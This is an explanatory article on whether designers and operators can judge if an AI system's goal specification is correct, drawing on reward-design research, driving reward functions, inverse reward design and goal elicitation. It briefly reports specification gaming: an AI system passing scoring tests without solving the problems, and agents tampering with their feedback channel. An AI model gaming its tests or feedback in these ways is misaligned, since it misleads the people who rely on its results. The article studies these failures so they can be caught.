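# Whether an operator can judge if an AI system's goal specification is correct

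## What a goal specification is and what it means for one to be correct

A goal specification defines what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should achieve. It may be a formula that awards points, a target state such as a mug on a certain shelf, a set of tests that software must pass, or a page of written rules. People build or train the system to do well by the specification, and anything they wanted but left out of it does not affect the system's behaviour. Two people may have a view on whether the specification is correct. The designer writes it, or writes the procedure by which the system learns it. The operator gives the system its task, sees its behaviour or results, and reacts to them.

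### A goal on a grid

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use a grid of cells, one of which is the goal. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from experience to collect more reward. In the grid, the agent's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moves up, down, left or right. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. For example, "go right until the wall, then up" is a policy, and whether it is a good one depends on where the goal is. A trajectory is one complete run, with all its states and actions.

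The reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and the total over a trajectory is the return. Economists would speak of utility, and engineers of cost, which has the opposite sign. Many problems give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, but Knox's grid does not, and a run there ends when the agent reaches the goal. If the starting cell or the effect of a move is random, policies are compared by their expected return, which is the average over the possible trajectories. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

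Knox's agent is supposed to reach the goal in the shortest mean time from any cell. A reward of -1 for every step expresses this exactly. An agent that starts four cells away and goes straight to the goal has a return of -4, and one that wanders for nine steps has a return of -9. The return is the negative of the time taken, so the policy with the highest expected return has the shortest mean time. A reward can also express the aim of chess exactly. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives 1 to a won position, -1 to a lost one and 0 to every other. This covers everything a player cares about, because the queen matters only as far as it helps the player win.

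### Who writes the goal and who uses it

On the grid, the designer might be a programmer who types in the -1, and the operator might be a warehouse worker who tells the machine which shelf to visit. A hobbyist might be both. AI companies also use "operator" for a business that deploys their model in its own product. The business may set the tasks and watch the results, or it may leave both to its customers, so this sense of the word only partly overlaps with the ordinary one.

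The literature is inconsistent about who specifies an AI system's goal. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, have a "human operator" specify the objective on one page and a "human designer" do it on the next. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, assign the work to the designer and define it broadly. For a reinforcement learning system, it includes the reward function, the environment in which the agent acts and the training algorithm. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from the user instead. They argue that reward functions are hard to design partly because the user understands the objective only implicitly. If they are right, the person who knows what is wanted can be different from the person able to write it down, and the first may be unable to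 put that knowledge into words.

### What was intended and what was written

Kenton and colleagues use Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini's distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. Rudner and Toner illustrate these terms with a robot that has to carry a mug. The ideal specification is that the mug reaches its new place within a certain time and that nothing, including the mug, breaks. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. Rudner and Toner also describe the revealed specification, which is what the robot does once it is at work.

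The gap can be hard for designers to see. In another of Rudner and Toner's cases, Amazon's engineers wanted a tool that gave high ratings to strong job applicants. They trained it on the résumés of people Amazon had hired, so its goal in practice was to give high ratings to applicants who resembled past hires. The engineers took several months to discover that the tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

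Systems engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the finished system meet the need. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes verification as the question of whether the builder built the system right, and validation as the question of whether they built the right system.

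A system can pass either check and fail the other. *The Singapore Consensus* cites an AI system whose programs passed the tests that scored its work without solving the problems behind them, so the tests were the wrong specification. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the reverse case, goal misgeneralisation. The rewards in training are correct and the system's abilities carry over to new situations, but the goal it learned does not carry over as its makers wished. An operator who sees such a system misbehave would be wrong to blame the reward function.

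The ideal specification is the designer's intention, but validation, in *The Singapore Consensus*, concerns the needs of "the user, developer, or society". A design specification could therefore match the designer's intention exactly and still fail validation, because the designer had misunderstood what the operator needed.

### Three standards of correctness

People who call a goal specification correct may be applying any of three standards.

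The most natural meaning of "correct" is that the specification matches the intention, so that the design specification agrees with the ideal specification. This is hard to check because nobody has a written copy of the ideal specification to compare against. The two can also agree without using the same numbers. A reward of -10 per step sets the agent on the grid the same task as -1 per step, and Knox notes that rescaling a reward function leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policies unless all trajectories from a given state have the same length, and runs that end at a goal vary in length. Adding 2 to the -1 on the grid makes each step earn +1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

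Another standard concerns only behaviour and requires every policy that is best under the specification to be acceptable. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) formalises this with a function that assigns 1 to each trajectory in line with human interests and 0 to all others. A reward function is aligned, with margins ε and δ, if every policy whose expected return is within ε of the maximum produces trajectories marked 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper notes that almost any reward function can be trivially repaired to meet this standard by adding a huge penalty for each trajectory marked 0. However, the repair is trivial only for someone who can already specify which trajectories are acceptable, which is the original difficulty.

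Failure by the behavioural standard is commonly called specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. Kenton and colleagues remark that an agent with a correct objective may still behave badly, for example by tampering with the channel that carries its feedback. "Correct" there can only mean that the objective matches the intention. If tampering is among the best ways to score, the objective has an unacceptable best policy and is therefore incorrect by the behavioural standard.

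The remaining standard is that a reward function, which ranks trajectories by their return, should rank them as a person would. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) calls a reward function human-aligned if it faithfully reflects the intended preferences over trajectories. Knox also requires the two rankings to agree on gambles between trajectories. In his example, a car's reward function gives a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for standing idle and -50 for a crash, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. But a drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function favors setting off over standing idle, and hardly any passenger would agree.

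If the orders agree on every gamble, the best policy by expected return is also the person's favourite, so it could be unacceptable only if the person favoured an unacceptable policy. Agreement in ranking is therefore the more demanding standard. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this agreement but warns that it may mislead if the preferences people give do not reflect what they really believe. Whether people can apply such ranking tests in practice is an empirical question.

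### Where the standards come apart

Knox offers two further reward functions for the grid, both tempting. One gives 1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. An agent can then increase its return without limit by repeatedly stepping away from the goal and back. This reward function is wrong by every standard, and anyone who watched the best policy under it for a minute would notice.

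The other gives 0 for a step towards the goal and -1 for any other step. The return is minus the number of wrong moves, so the best policy makes none and takes a shortest route from every cell. This is exactly the behaviour the designer wanted, and an operator watching it on this grid could not tell it from the behaviour that -1 per step produces.

Yet the reward function does not match the intention, because it penalizes wrong moves rather than time, so it can rank a slower run above a faster one. Suppose that moving into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was, and that the agent starts beside the wall, four cells from the goal. In one run it bumps into the wall three times and then goes straight to the goal, which takes seven steps and includes three wrong moves, for a return of -3. In another it takes two steps away from the goal, then turns around and goes straight there, which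 takes eight steps but includes only two wrong moves, for a higher return of -2.

This matters even though the best policy does neither, Knox argues, because somebody might move the goal or the designer might have been mistaken about which moves lead to it. The designer of this reward function worked out the route and wrote it into the reward. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells with a limit of ten steps, and the goal moves from the right-hand end to the left-hand end while the reward function stays the same. Five steps left now reach the goal with a return of -5. Five steps right reach the empty cell where the goal used to be without penalty, and the agent can spend the other five steps moving off and on that cell for a total return of -3. The best policy therefore ignores the goal. (Without the time limit, the penalties for moving back and forth would eventually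 add up to more than 5, and the best policy would still go left.) With a reward of -1 per step, the same two runs have returns of -5 and -10, so the agent does better by reaching the goal, and the reward function doesn't need to be rewritten.

So a reward function meets the behavioural standard only relative to a setting. It can pass on the grid that the designer and the operator have both checked and still fail on a different one.

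### When a difference does harm

A written goal can differ from the intended one without being defective. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain why in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Let *I*(π) be the expected value of a policy π by the intended goal and *W*(π) its expected value by the written one. If *W*(π) = *a*·*I*(π) + *b* for every policy, with *a* positive, the two values may differ for every policy, but both goals rank the policies in the same order. (The constant *b* does not affect this order because it is added once to each policy's total, whereas the constant on the grid was added at every step.) Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether some policy that maximises *W* is unacceptable. If one is, they call this a possible defect rather than a forecast, because permissions or other safeguards may block the policy, and a trained system need not maximise its training criterion.

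They also show how much a bounded error can lower *I*. Suppose that *W* and *I* differ by at most *e* for every policy. Then the policy that is best by *W* falls short of the best possible *I* by at most 2*e*, because the written goal can overrate that policy by at most *e* and underrate the policy that is best by *I* by at most *e*. The bound relies on the error being at most *e* for every policy, and an error that looks slight in the reward function can be large for the one policy that exploits it.

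*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which Van Roy repeats in his lecture notes. An agent waits in a common state, with reward 0, and can pass through an intermediate state, with reward -1, to a final state with a large reward *M*. It then returns to the common state for a long wait. A designer who values the intermediate state because it leads to the final one gives it a reward of *M*/20 instead of -1. If *M* is 20, that reward is 1. But the agent can stay in the intermediate state forever and collect 1 at every step, which is better on average than collecting 20 once in a very long while. Under the intended rewards, it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible average. The size of the error in the reward function did not indicate how much damage it would do, and someone who read the three numbers without working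 out the best policy could easily have missed it.

### Wiener's condition

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want and not a showy imitation of it. His warning applies to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that we lack the data to intervene before they have finished. When people can intervene, they have a second chance to find out that the purpose was wrong.

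Wiener doubted that this second chance was worth much. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He adds that automation removes an effective understanding of many of the machine's steps from the mind of "the designer and operator".

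The designer must be quite sure in advance that the specification is correct, and can read it but has not yet seen what it leads to. The operator, who must discover any error in time, sees some of the results but may never have read the specification. The question is whether either of them has enough information to judge whether the specification is correct.

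## How designers check the goals they write

Most designers of reward functions write a first version, see what results and correct it, instead of trying, as Wiener asked, to be quite sure in advance. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 had refined their latest one by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, heard the same from all eight research teams that described how they had arrived at a reward function for a self-driving car.

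### Trial and error

The designer writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent has learned to do, adjusts the reward and trains again. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 15 of the 24 respondents had started from intuition about how the agent would learn and 15 from someone else's reward function. Only 10 had started from a performance objective for the task. To judge the result, 18 watched the trained agent, 15 plotted some measure of its performance and two scored example trajectories.

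Watching an agent shows only how it behaves after one course of training. If it behaves badly, either the reward function encourages the bad behaviour or the agent has not yet learned to collect the reward, and the two can look alike. When an agent had stopped improving too early, 13 of the respondents changed the reward function and 11 changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Knox and colleagues describe a calculation that helps to tell which is at fault. The designer takes a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. If it has the lower return, the designer should suspect the training.

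Adjusting a reward also tends to mix two jobs, stating the task and helping the agent learn it. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else may state the task exactly, but an agent that hardly ever succeeds learns little from it. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that looks helpful, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed. Some rewarded overtaking, and others penalised leaving the middle of the lane or changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Some shaping methods provably leave the set of best policies unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail discussed such a guarantee.

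### Thirty designers and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched people design, giving 30 participants an hour each to train an agent on a small grid. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. The paper calls them "experts", which slightly overstates their experience, since most were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates.

The agent has 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ends its hunger for one step, but works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends its thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. A reward function here assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The aim translates directly into 1 for the two states without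 hunger and 0 for the other two, and every available algorithm could learn from those rewards. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, chose an algorithm and its settings, and submitted their best combination.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward function and compared its performance with that of the best policy under the plain one. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Some participants may never have seen the harder layout. Each new agent got one of 12 placements at random, four of them with opposite corners, so a participant who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing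 food and water in opposite corners.

Most of the errors came from choosing rewards by asking how good each state was to be in, as 83% of the participants did. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry and -1 to being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to drink forever. An agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 at almost every step. If it sets out for food nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, it has about a 39% chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of getting there before its thirst returns. Once its thirst returns, it has to walk back to the water at -1 per step.

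Another participant explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet this participant's own reward function gave that state 0.5. The function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The 53% figure should not be taken as a general failure rate, because participants worked on one artificial task under time pressure, and their bonus depended on how well the trained agent did rather than on whether they wrote a correct reward. The result is still worrying because the task was easy: the instructions stated the aim in a sentence, and copying it out would have passed. The researchers could count the failures only because they had fixed the true measure of success beforehand. Booth and colleagues admit that finding that measure is often the hard part outside an experiment.

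### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward function can also become suited to the algorithm the designer tested it with. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. To measure it, they took 5,196 reward functions for the grid and trained agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They then trained again after changing one setting, such as the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. The correlation between the two rankings of reward functions would be near 1 if the same functions did well both times, but between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 it was 0.07.

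Part of that may be a change of goal, since the discount factor is part of the return and can alter which policy is best. The comparison between algorithms is easier to interpret. Booth and colleagues used 107 reward functions that participants had written at some point and that encoded the task at least in the easy layouts. They trained agents on them with Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks. For the six pairs of algorithms, the correlations ranged from -0.08 to 0.25. One reward function produced 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million under an algorithm called DDQN, but only 107 under another, A2C. The gap was smaller but still large when they repeated the comparison 30 times.

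The participants showed the same pattern. Twenty-two had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected another of their own that did far better with at least one standard algorithm. One participant rejected a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

So when an agent improves from one version to the next, the designer may only have made the reward suit the learner better, without improving the goal itself. That fit may not last, since Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial ones, which puts the reward function in conditions where nobody has tested it. They accept adjusting a reward after watching an agent only if the designer is tuning a shaping reward kept separate from the true one, or if the behaviour has changed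 the designer's mind about what the task should measure and the adjustment reflects only that change.

### Checks that need little or no training

Knox and colleagues propose eight "sanity checks" on a reward function:

1. Does any part of it guide behaviour instead of measuring an outcome?
2. Where people agree that one trajectory is better than another, does it rank the two the same way?
3. Does it accept risks that people would refuse?
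4. If trained agents have a bad habit, does it encourage that habit?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that somebody wants?
6. Do two parts of it measure the same outcome?
7. Did the designer tune it to improve an agent's performance?
8. Is the written description of the task incomplete, for instance without the discount factor or the conditions that end a run?

A bad answer to any of the first four identifies a fault in the reward function, while the others only give grounds for suspicion.

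The check on rankings needs no more than arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked, on the presumption that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. The designers of CARLA, an open driving simulator, had published this reward function for each step:

*r* = Δ*d* + 0.05Δ*v* − 0.00002Δ*c* − 2Δ*s* − 2Δ*o*

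Here Δ*d* is the progress along the route in metres, Δ*v* the change in speed in km/h and Δ*c* the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δ*s* and Δ*o* measure how much further the car has strayed onto the pavement and into the other lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes with total damage after 500 m. It earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for the lane and 0.00002 for the crash. Its return is about 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

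Nine of the published reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where, as Knox and colleagues say, real-world safety standards do not apply. The returns are estimates based on assumptions about speed and route length, but with a gap of 501 to 0, they could be off by a good deal without changing the order.

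The two reward functions that passed still allowed too much risk. One was for crossing an intersection, and it gave a crash a return of -10.1, standing still -1 and a successful crossing 0.8. Setting off with a probability *p* of success has the same expected return as standing still if 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1, which gives *p* = 0.835. Under this reward function, a car should therefore drive if it succeeds more than 83.5% of the time, or crashes less than about once every 110 metres. Knox and colleagues estimate that even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving over standing still for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers.

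The CARLA reward function shows that setting an acceptable level of risk is much harder than ranking outcomes. A penalty of 502 for total damage would rank crashing just below staying parked. But a complete drive is worth 1,003, so the best policy would still drive even if only one trip in a thousand succeeded. To make driving worse than parking whenever fewer than 99 trips in 100 succeed, the penalty has to be about 99,800. A designer would not arrive at that number by judging how bad a crash feels compared with a metre of progress.

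Knox and colleagues accept that so large a penalty could ruin the training, because an agent that still drives badly would correctly learn not to move. They suggest starting from a better driver, or using temporary shaping that starts with a smaller penalty and raises it to its true value. A designer who instead lowers the penalty permanently to get the car moving has changed the goal to suit a poor driver.

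*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also concerns autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating reward functions. It questions whether this one is practical, because people have to do the checks by hand and, in a domain as complex as driving, cannot feasibly verify that a reward function never encourages unwanted behaviour. It suggests building on programs that automatically generate critical traffic scenarios. The objection is sound for loophole searches, which have no natural end. It is weaker for comparing two trajectories that somebody has already thought of, which takes a few minutes and would have exposed faults in seven of nine published reward functions.

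Harder cases than a crash raise the question of whose ranking counts. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents among those with an interest in how a car drives, and in 2021 they knew of no research on how to measure a reward function's conformity to such interests. (The measure of agreement in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is a later attempt at part of this.)

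### The written reward as evidence

These checks are all meant to make the written reward correct. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead assume that it will be wrong somewhere and change how the robot uses it. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward function that works well on both. The robot then comes to a field of lava, which the reward function doesn't penalize, so a robot that follows the function literally drives into the lava.

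Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and as evidence only for the settings Alice had in mind. They take the return of a trajectory to be a weighted sum. A list φ of features records, for example, how many steps the trajectory took and how many cells of grass it crossed, and a list *w* gives each feature its weight. Let *w̃* be the weights that Alice wrote, *w*\* the weights she intended and *M̃* the setting for which she wrote them. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's trajectories when it follows *w̃* in *M̃*. The model of Alice is then

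*P*(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β *w*\*·φ̃)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The better the behaviour that a reward function produces in *M̃*, judged by what Alice intended, the more likely she is to write it. The number β expresses how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this into an estimate of what she intended:

*P*(*w*\* = *w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ *P*(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ̃) / *Z̃*(*w*)

*P*(*w*) is the probability the robot assigned to the weights *w* before it saw the reward function. *Z̃*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written, so weights under which everything scores highly gain no advantage.

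*M̃* contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whatever reward function Alice writes. The weight of lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and *Z̃*, and the robot stays exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It does learn something about grass, because *M̃* contains grass and Alice's reward function kept the robot off it.

The uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected return, because that amounts to using the average weight, and the average for lava may well be 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible weights and choose the trajectory with the best worst case. Suppose that each step has a reward of -1, that a short route takes four steps, two of them through lava, and that a detour takes eight. If the sampled weights for lava are -10, 0 and 10, the short route has a return of -24, -4 or 16, while the detour always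 has -8, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would make the same detour around a pot of gold it had never seen before, and they expect that the robot will have to ask the designer more questions.

In simulation, robots that reasoned this way ran into lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. The advantage persisted when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical readings for each cell. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, which may mistake lava for the target.

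The researchers, however, supplied the faulty reward functions themselves, so the experiment could not show whether people err in the way the formula assumes. In the study by Booth and colleagues, the number of valid reward functions fell from 25 in the easy layout to 14 in the hard one, which fits the formula's assumption that a written reward is reliable only for the settings its designer had in mind. But five participants failed even in the easy layout, and most shared the habit of scoring states one at a time, whereas the formula treats mistakes as unsystematic. The formula also assumes that there is one intended reward function to recover, which some researchers dispute. Alice no longer has to foresee lava, but the robot still needs an accurate record of *M̃*, so somebody has to know which settings she had in mind.

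### What a proof establishes

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising Moon. In *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith concludes that a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

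A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. The specification describes the result, such as one milk delivery at each store with the least possible driving. The program gives the steps, such as driving four blocks north, turning right, and stopping at the grocery on the corner. But the designers write both in terms of a model, their simplified account of the part of the world that matters, and the proof does not compare that model with the world. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The designers at Thule had not predicted lunar reflections, so there is no reason to think that a specification they wrote would have mentioned them.

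He also argues that designers can hardly predict what operators will do, so they are tempted to specify only how the system responds to each possible operator action. They may then prove that the system raises a certain line by three volts, but not that it will launch a missile only if the attack is real, which is what everyone wanted to know.

In 1985, verification could handle programs of a few hundred lines, and Smith mentions an estimate that the missile defence system then under discussion would need at least ten million. His argument does not depend on this gap, because a proof about ten million lines would still be a proof about a model. The same argument applies to calculating the best policy under a reward function. The policies Booth and colleagues computed for their grid were informative about the task only because the researchers had defined the task themselves.

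### Tests as specifications

Smith gives an example of a faulty specification for a program that splits a number *C* into factors. The specification asks for numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Somebody proves that the program meets the specification, then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. If the specification is revised to forbid the number 1, a program could still answer -1 and -14. Nobody had thought to rule out these answers until one of them appeared.

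A set of software tests is a specification of the same kind, but it covers only the inputs that somebody chose to test. A test that multiplies the two answers and compares the product with 14 would wrongly accept 1 and 14. An AI system can therefore pass the tests that score its programs without solving the problem, as in the case that *The Singapore Consensus* cites. It is just as easy to write a test that rejects a correct answer. For example, a test that expects "2 and 7" rejects a program that returns 7 and 2.

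Smith uses a contract for a refrigerator to show how a specification can accept a bad product or reject a good one. If the contract asks only for a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a certain volume and a limit on power and cost, a supplier could deliver a chilled plastic bag. A good refrigerator would also count as defective under the temperature rule if the customer put a toaster in it and switched the toaster on. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which a program that runs tests doesn't have.

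A designer has to read individual programs to find out whether a test is too lax or too strict, because the share of programs that pass doesn't reveal either fault. They need to read programs that passed to find a lax test, and programs that failed to find a strict one. In both cases they also need the original problem statement, because the tests can't show which requirements their author forgot.

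### Testing in the field

Smith acknowledges that engineers do not rely on proofs alone. They also put a system to work, see where it fails, and revise both the program and the specification. He writes that most programs win acceptance because they have proved fairly reliable for some time where people use them, and that a proof is "at best added insurance". A model leaves things out, but action takes place in the whole world. When an industrial robot closes its claws on a wheel, for example, the result shows whether its model of the wheel was right.

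He says this kind of learning works only if whoever acts can sense the result, judge it, revise the model and survive the mistake. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory failed to sense the result. The last condition can't be met with a missile defence system, because the only real test would be a war.

Testing in simulation cannot replace testing in the field, because designers build the simulation from a model too. If they forgot to account for the Moon in the warning system, they will probably forget it in the simulation. Five of the ten driving projects that Knox and colleagues studied most closely used the CARLA simulator. Trial and error there can reveal that a car drives in circles to collect points, but not that it mishandles a hazard missing from the simulator.

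Even so, the driving projects offer some evidence that iteration helps. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in them, and suggest that trial and error had probably removed any that existed. Yet most of the same reward functions ranked crashing above staying parked. Designers had fixed the problems they could see in their trained agents but not this one, which only a calculation would have shown.

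The radar system at Thule was already in use when it mistook the rising Moon for a threat. The people who met to assess the warning did not believe it, for reasons that did not come from the radar echoes. The station was new, international tension was not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York.

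## How an operator's beliefs about the system shape the goal they give

An operator who gives an AI system a goal relies on beliefs about what the system can do, what its actions lead to and what conditions it starts in. These beliefs form a model of the world that can leave out something important, as the model used by the designers of the warning system at Thule left out the rising Moon. If the operator's beliefs are wrong, a goal can look complete to them and still allow behaviour they would never accept. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that research on misspecified goals had overlooked this cause because it focused on the difficulty of writing reward functions. They therefore study a much simpler kind of goal, a list of facts that should be true when the system has finished.

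### A cup of tea

An operator asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, and the shortest plan is to use those. The operator wants tea made with good leaves, but forgot to mention quality or did not realise that the robot might use the poor ones. Suppose the operator also tells the robot to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The operator does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders. The robot cannot follow this plan, but the plan suggests something that the request alone did not, which is that the operator cares about the quality of the leaves. Few people would ask a robot to climb a ladder for leaves they didn't care about.

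Mechergui and Sreedharan use two domain models. A domain model lists the robot's possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one makes true or false. They treat the robot's model, *D*ᴿ, as correct. The operator's model, *D*ᴴ, contains the operator's beliefs about the robot, including that it can climb ladders. The two models may also differ on what is true at the start. The operator states a goal *G*, "the tea is made", which is only part of the full goal *G*\*, "the tea is made and the leaves are good".

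The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions, carried out from the robot's actual starting point, makes everything in *G* true but not everything in *G*\*. Making tea with the poor leaves is one such sequence. The definition is strict because it counts every sequence that reaches the stated goal, not only the best ones. If the good leaves were nearest, the robot would do what the operator hoped, but the goal would still be misaligned because the robot could have used the poor ones. In a kitchen without poor leaves, the same goal would not be misaligned, provided nothing else was missing from it.

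The operator's beliefs explain why a sensible person would give a misaligned goal and why they may be unable to fix it, though those beliefs are not part of this definition.

### Why "is that all you want?" fails

Mechergui and Sreedharan expect that a robot won't find out what a request for tea leaves out by asking whether tea is all the operator needs, because the missing facts are often ones the operator takes for granted rather than ones they forgot. For example, an operator would never think to specify that the tea must contain water, because they can't imagine anyone making it without. They check the request against the same beliefs they used to write it, so it still looks complete.

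The same operator can easily answer "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that people recognise what they want when asked about it, even if they can't list it. The difficulty is then for the robot to find the right question, because countless facts could be true or false after somebody has made tea, and asking about most of them would waste the operator's time.

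### How the robot chooses its questions

The robot can use the operator's plan to shorten the list. It works out where the plan would lead if *D*ᴴ were true, which gives it all the facts the operator expects to hold at the end. If the plan would satisfy the operator, *G*\* must be among those facts. They include things that matter to the operator, such as the good leaves, and by-products, such as the ladder standing next to the cupboard.

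The robot first checks whether it can achieve the stated goal. If so, it checks whether it can also bring about every fact the operator expects. If it can, it does that without asking anything, because the result will include the full goal, whatever it is. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time. When the operator says a fact matters, the robot adds it to the goal and gives up if it can no longer achieve the whole goal. When the operator says a fact doesn't matter, the robot drops it and checks whether it can now achieve all the rest. As soon as it can, it stops asking and acts.

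To decide which question comes first, the robot estimates how likely each fact is to be part of the goal and how much the answer would settle. The estimate of likelihood uses the length of the operator's plan. Let *c* be the number of actions in that plan and *c*(*f*) the number in the shortest plan that, according to *D*ᴴ, achieves the stated goal and the fact *f* together. Then

*P*(*f* is in *G*\*) ∝ exp(−β |*c* − *c*(*f*)|)

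where β expresses how reliably the operator chooses short plans. The idea is that a person who proposes a longer plan than the stated goal requires probably has a reason, and a fact that accounts for the extra length is a good candidate.

In the tea example, suppose the operator also knows about the poor leaves. By their own model, tea alone takes two actions (take the nearest leaves, make the tea), but their plan has five. Good leaves would require five, so the difference from the plan's length is 0 and the weight is 1. A ladder next to the cupboard would require only four, because the robot could fetch it, place it and then use the poor leaves. With β = 1, its weight is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. But "the robot has climbed the ladder" would also require five actions, so its weight is 1. The robot therefore can't tell from the plan whether the operator wanted good leaves or wanted it to climb the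 ladder, and it has to ask.

Over ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average and never more than eight. One question about climbing the ladder would have been enough, because that was the only expected fact the robot could not bring about. Assuming the robot had eight facts to ask about, choosing them at random would have taken 4.5 questions on average to reach the ladder, so the ranking barely reduced the number of questions here.

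Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, five from each of five domains. They simulated the operator by taking the robot's model and deleting some preconditions and some effects that undo facts. These operators therefore believed that the robot could take actions when it couldn't, and that its actions undid fewer facts than they really did. The stated goal was the full goal with one fact removed. For comparison, they counted the questions a robot would need if it asked about every expected fact outside the stated goal.

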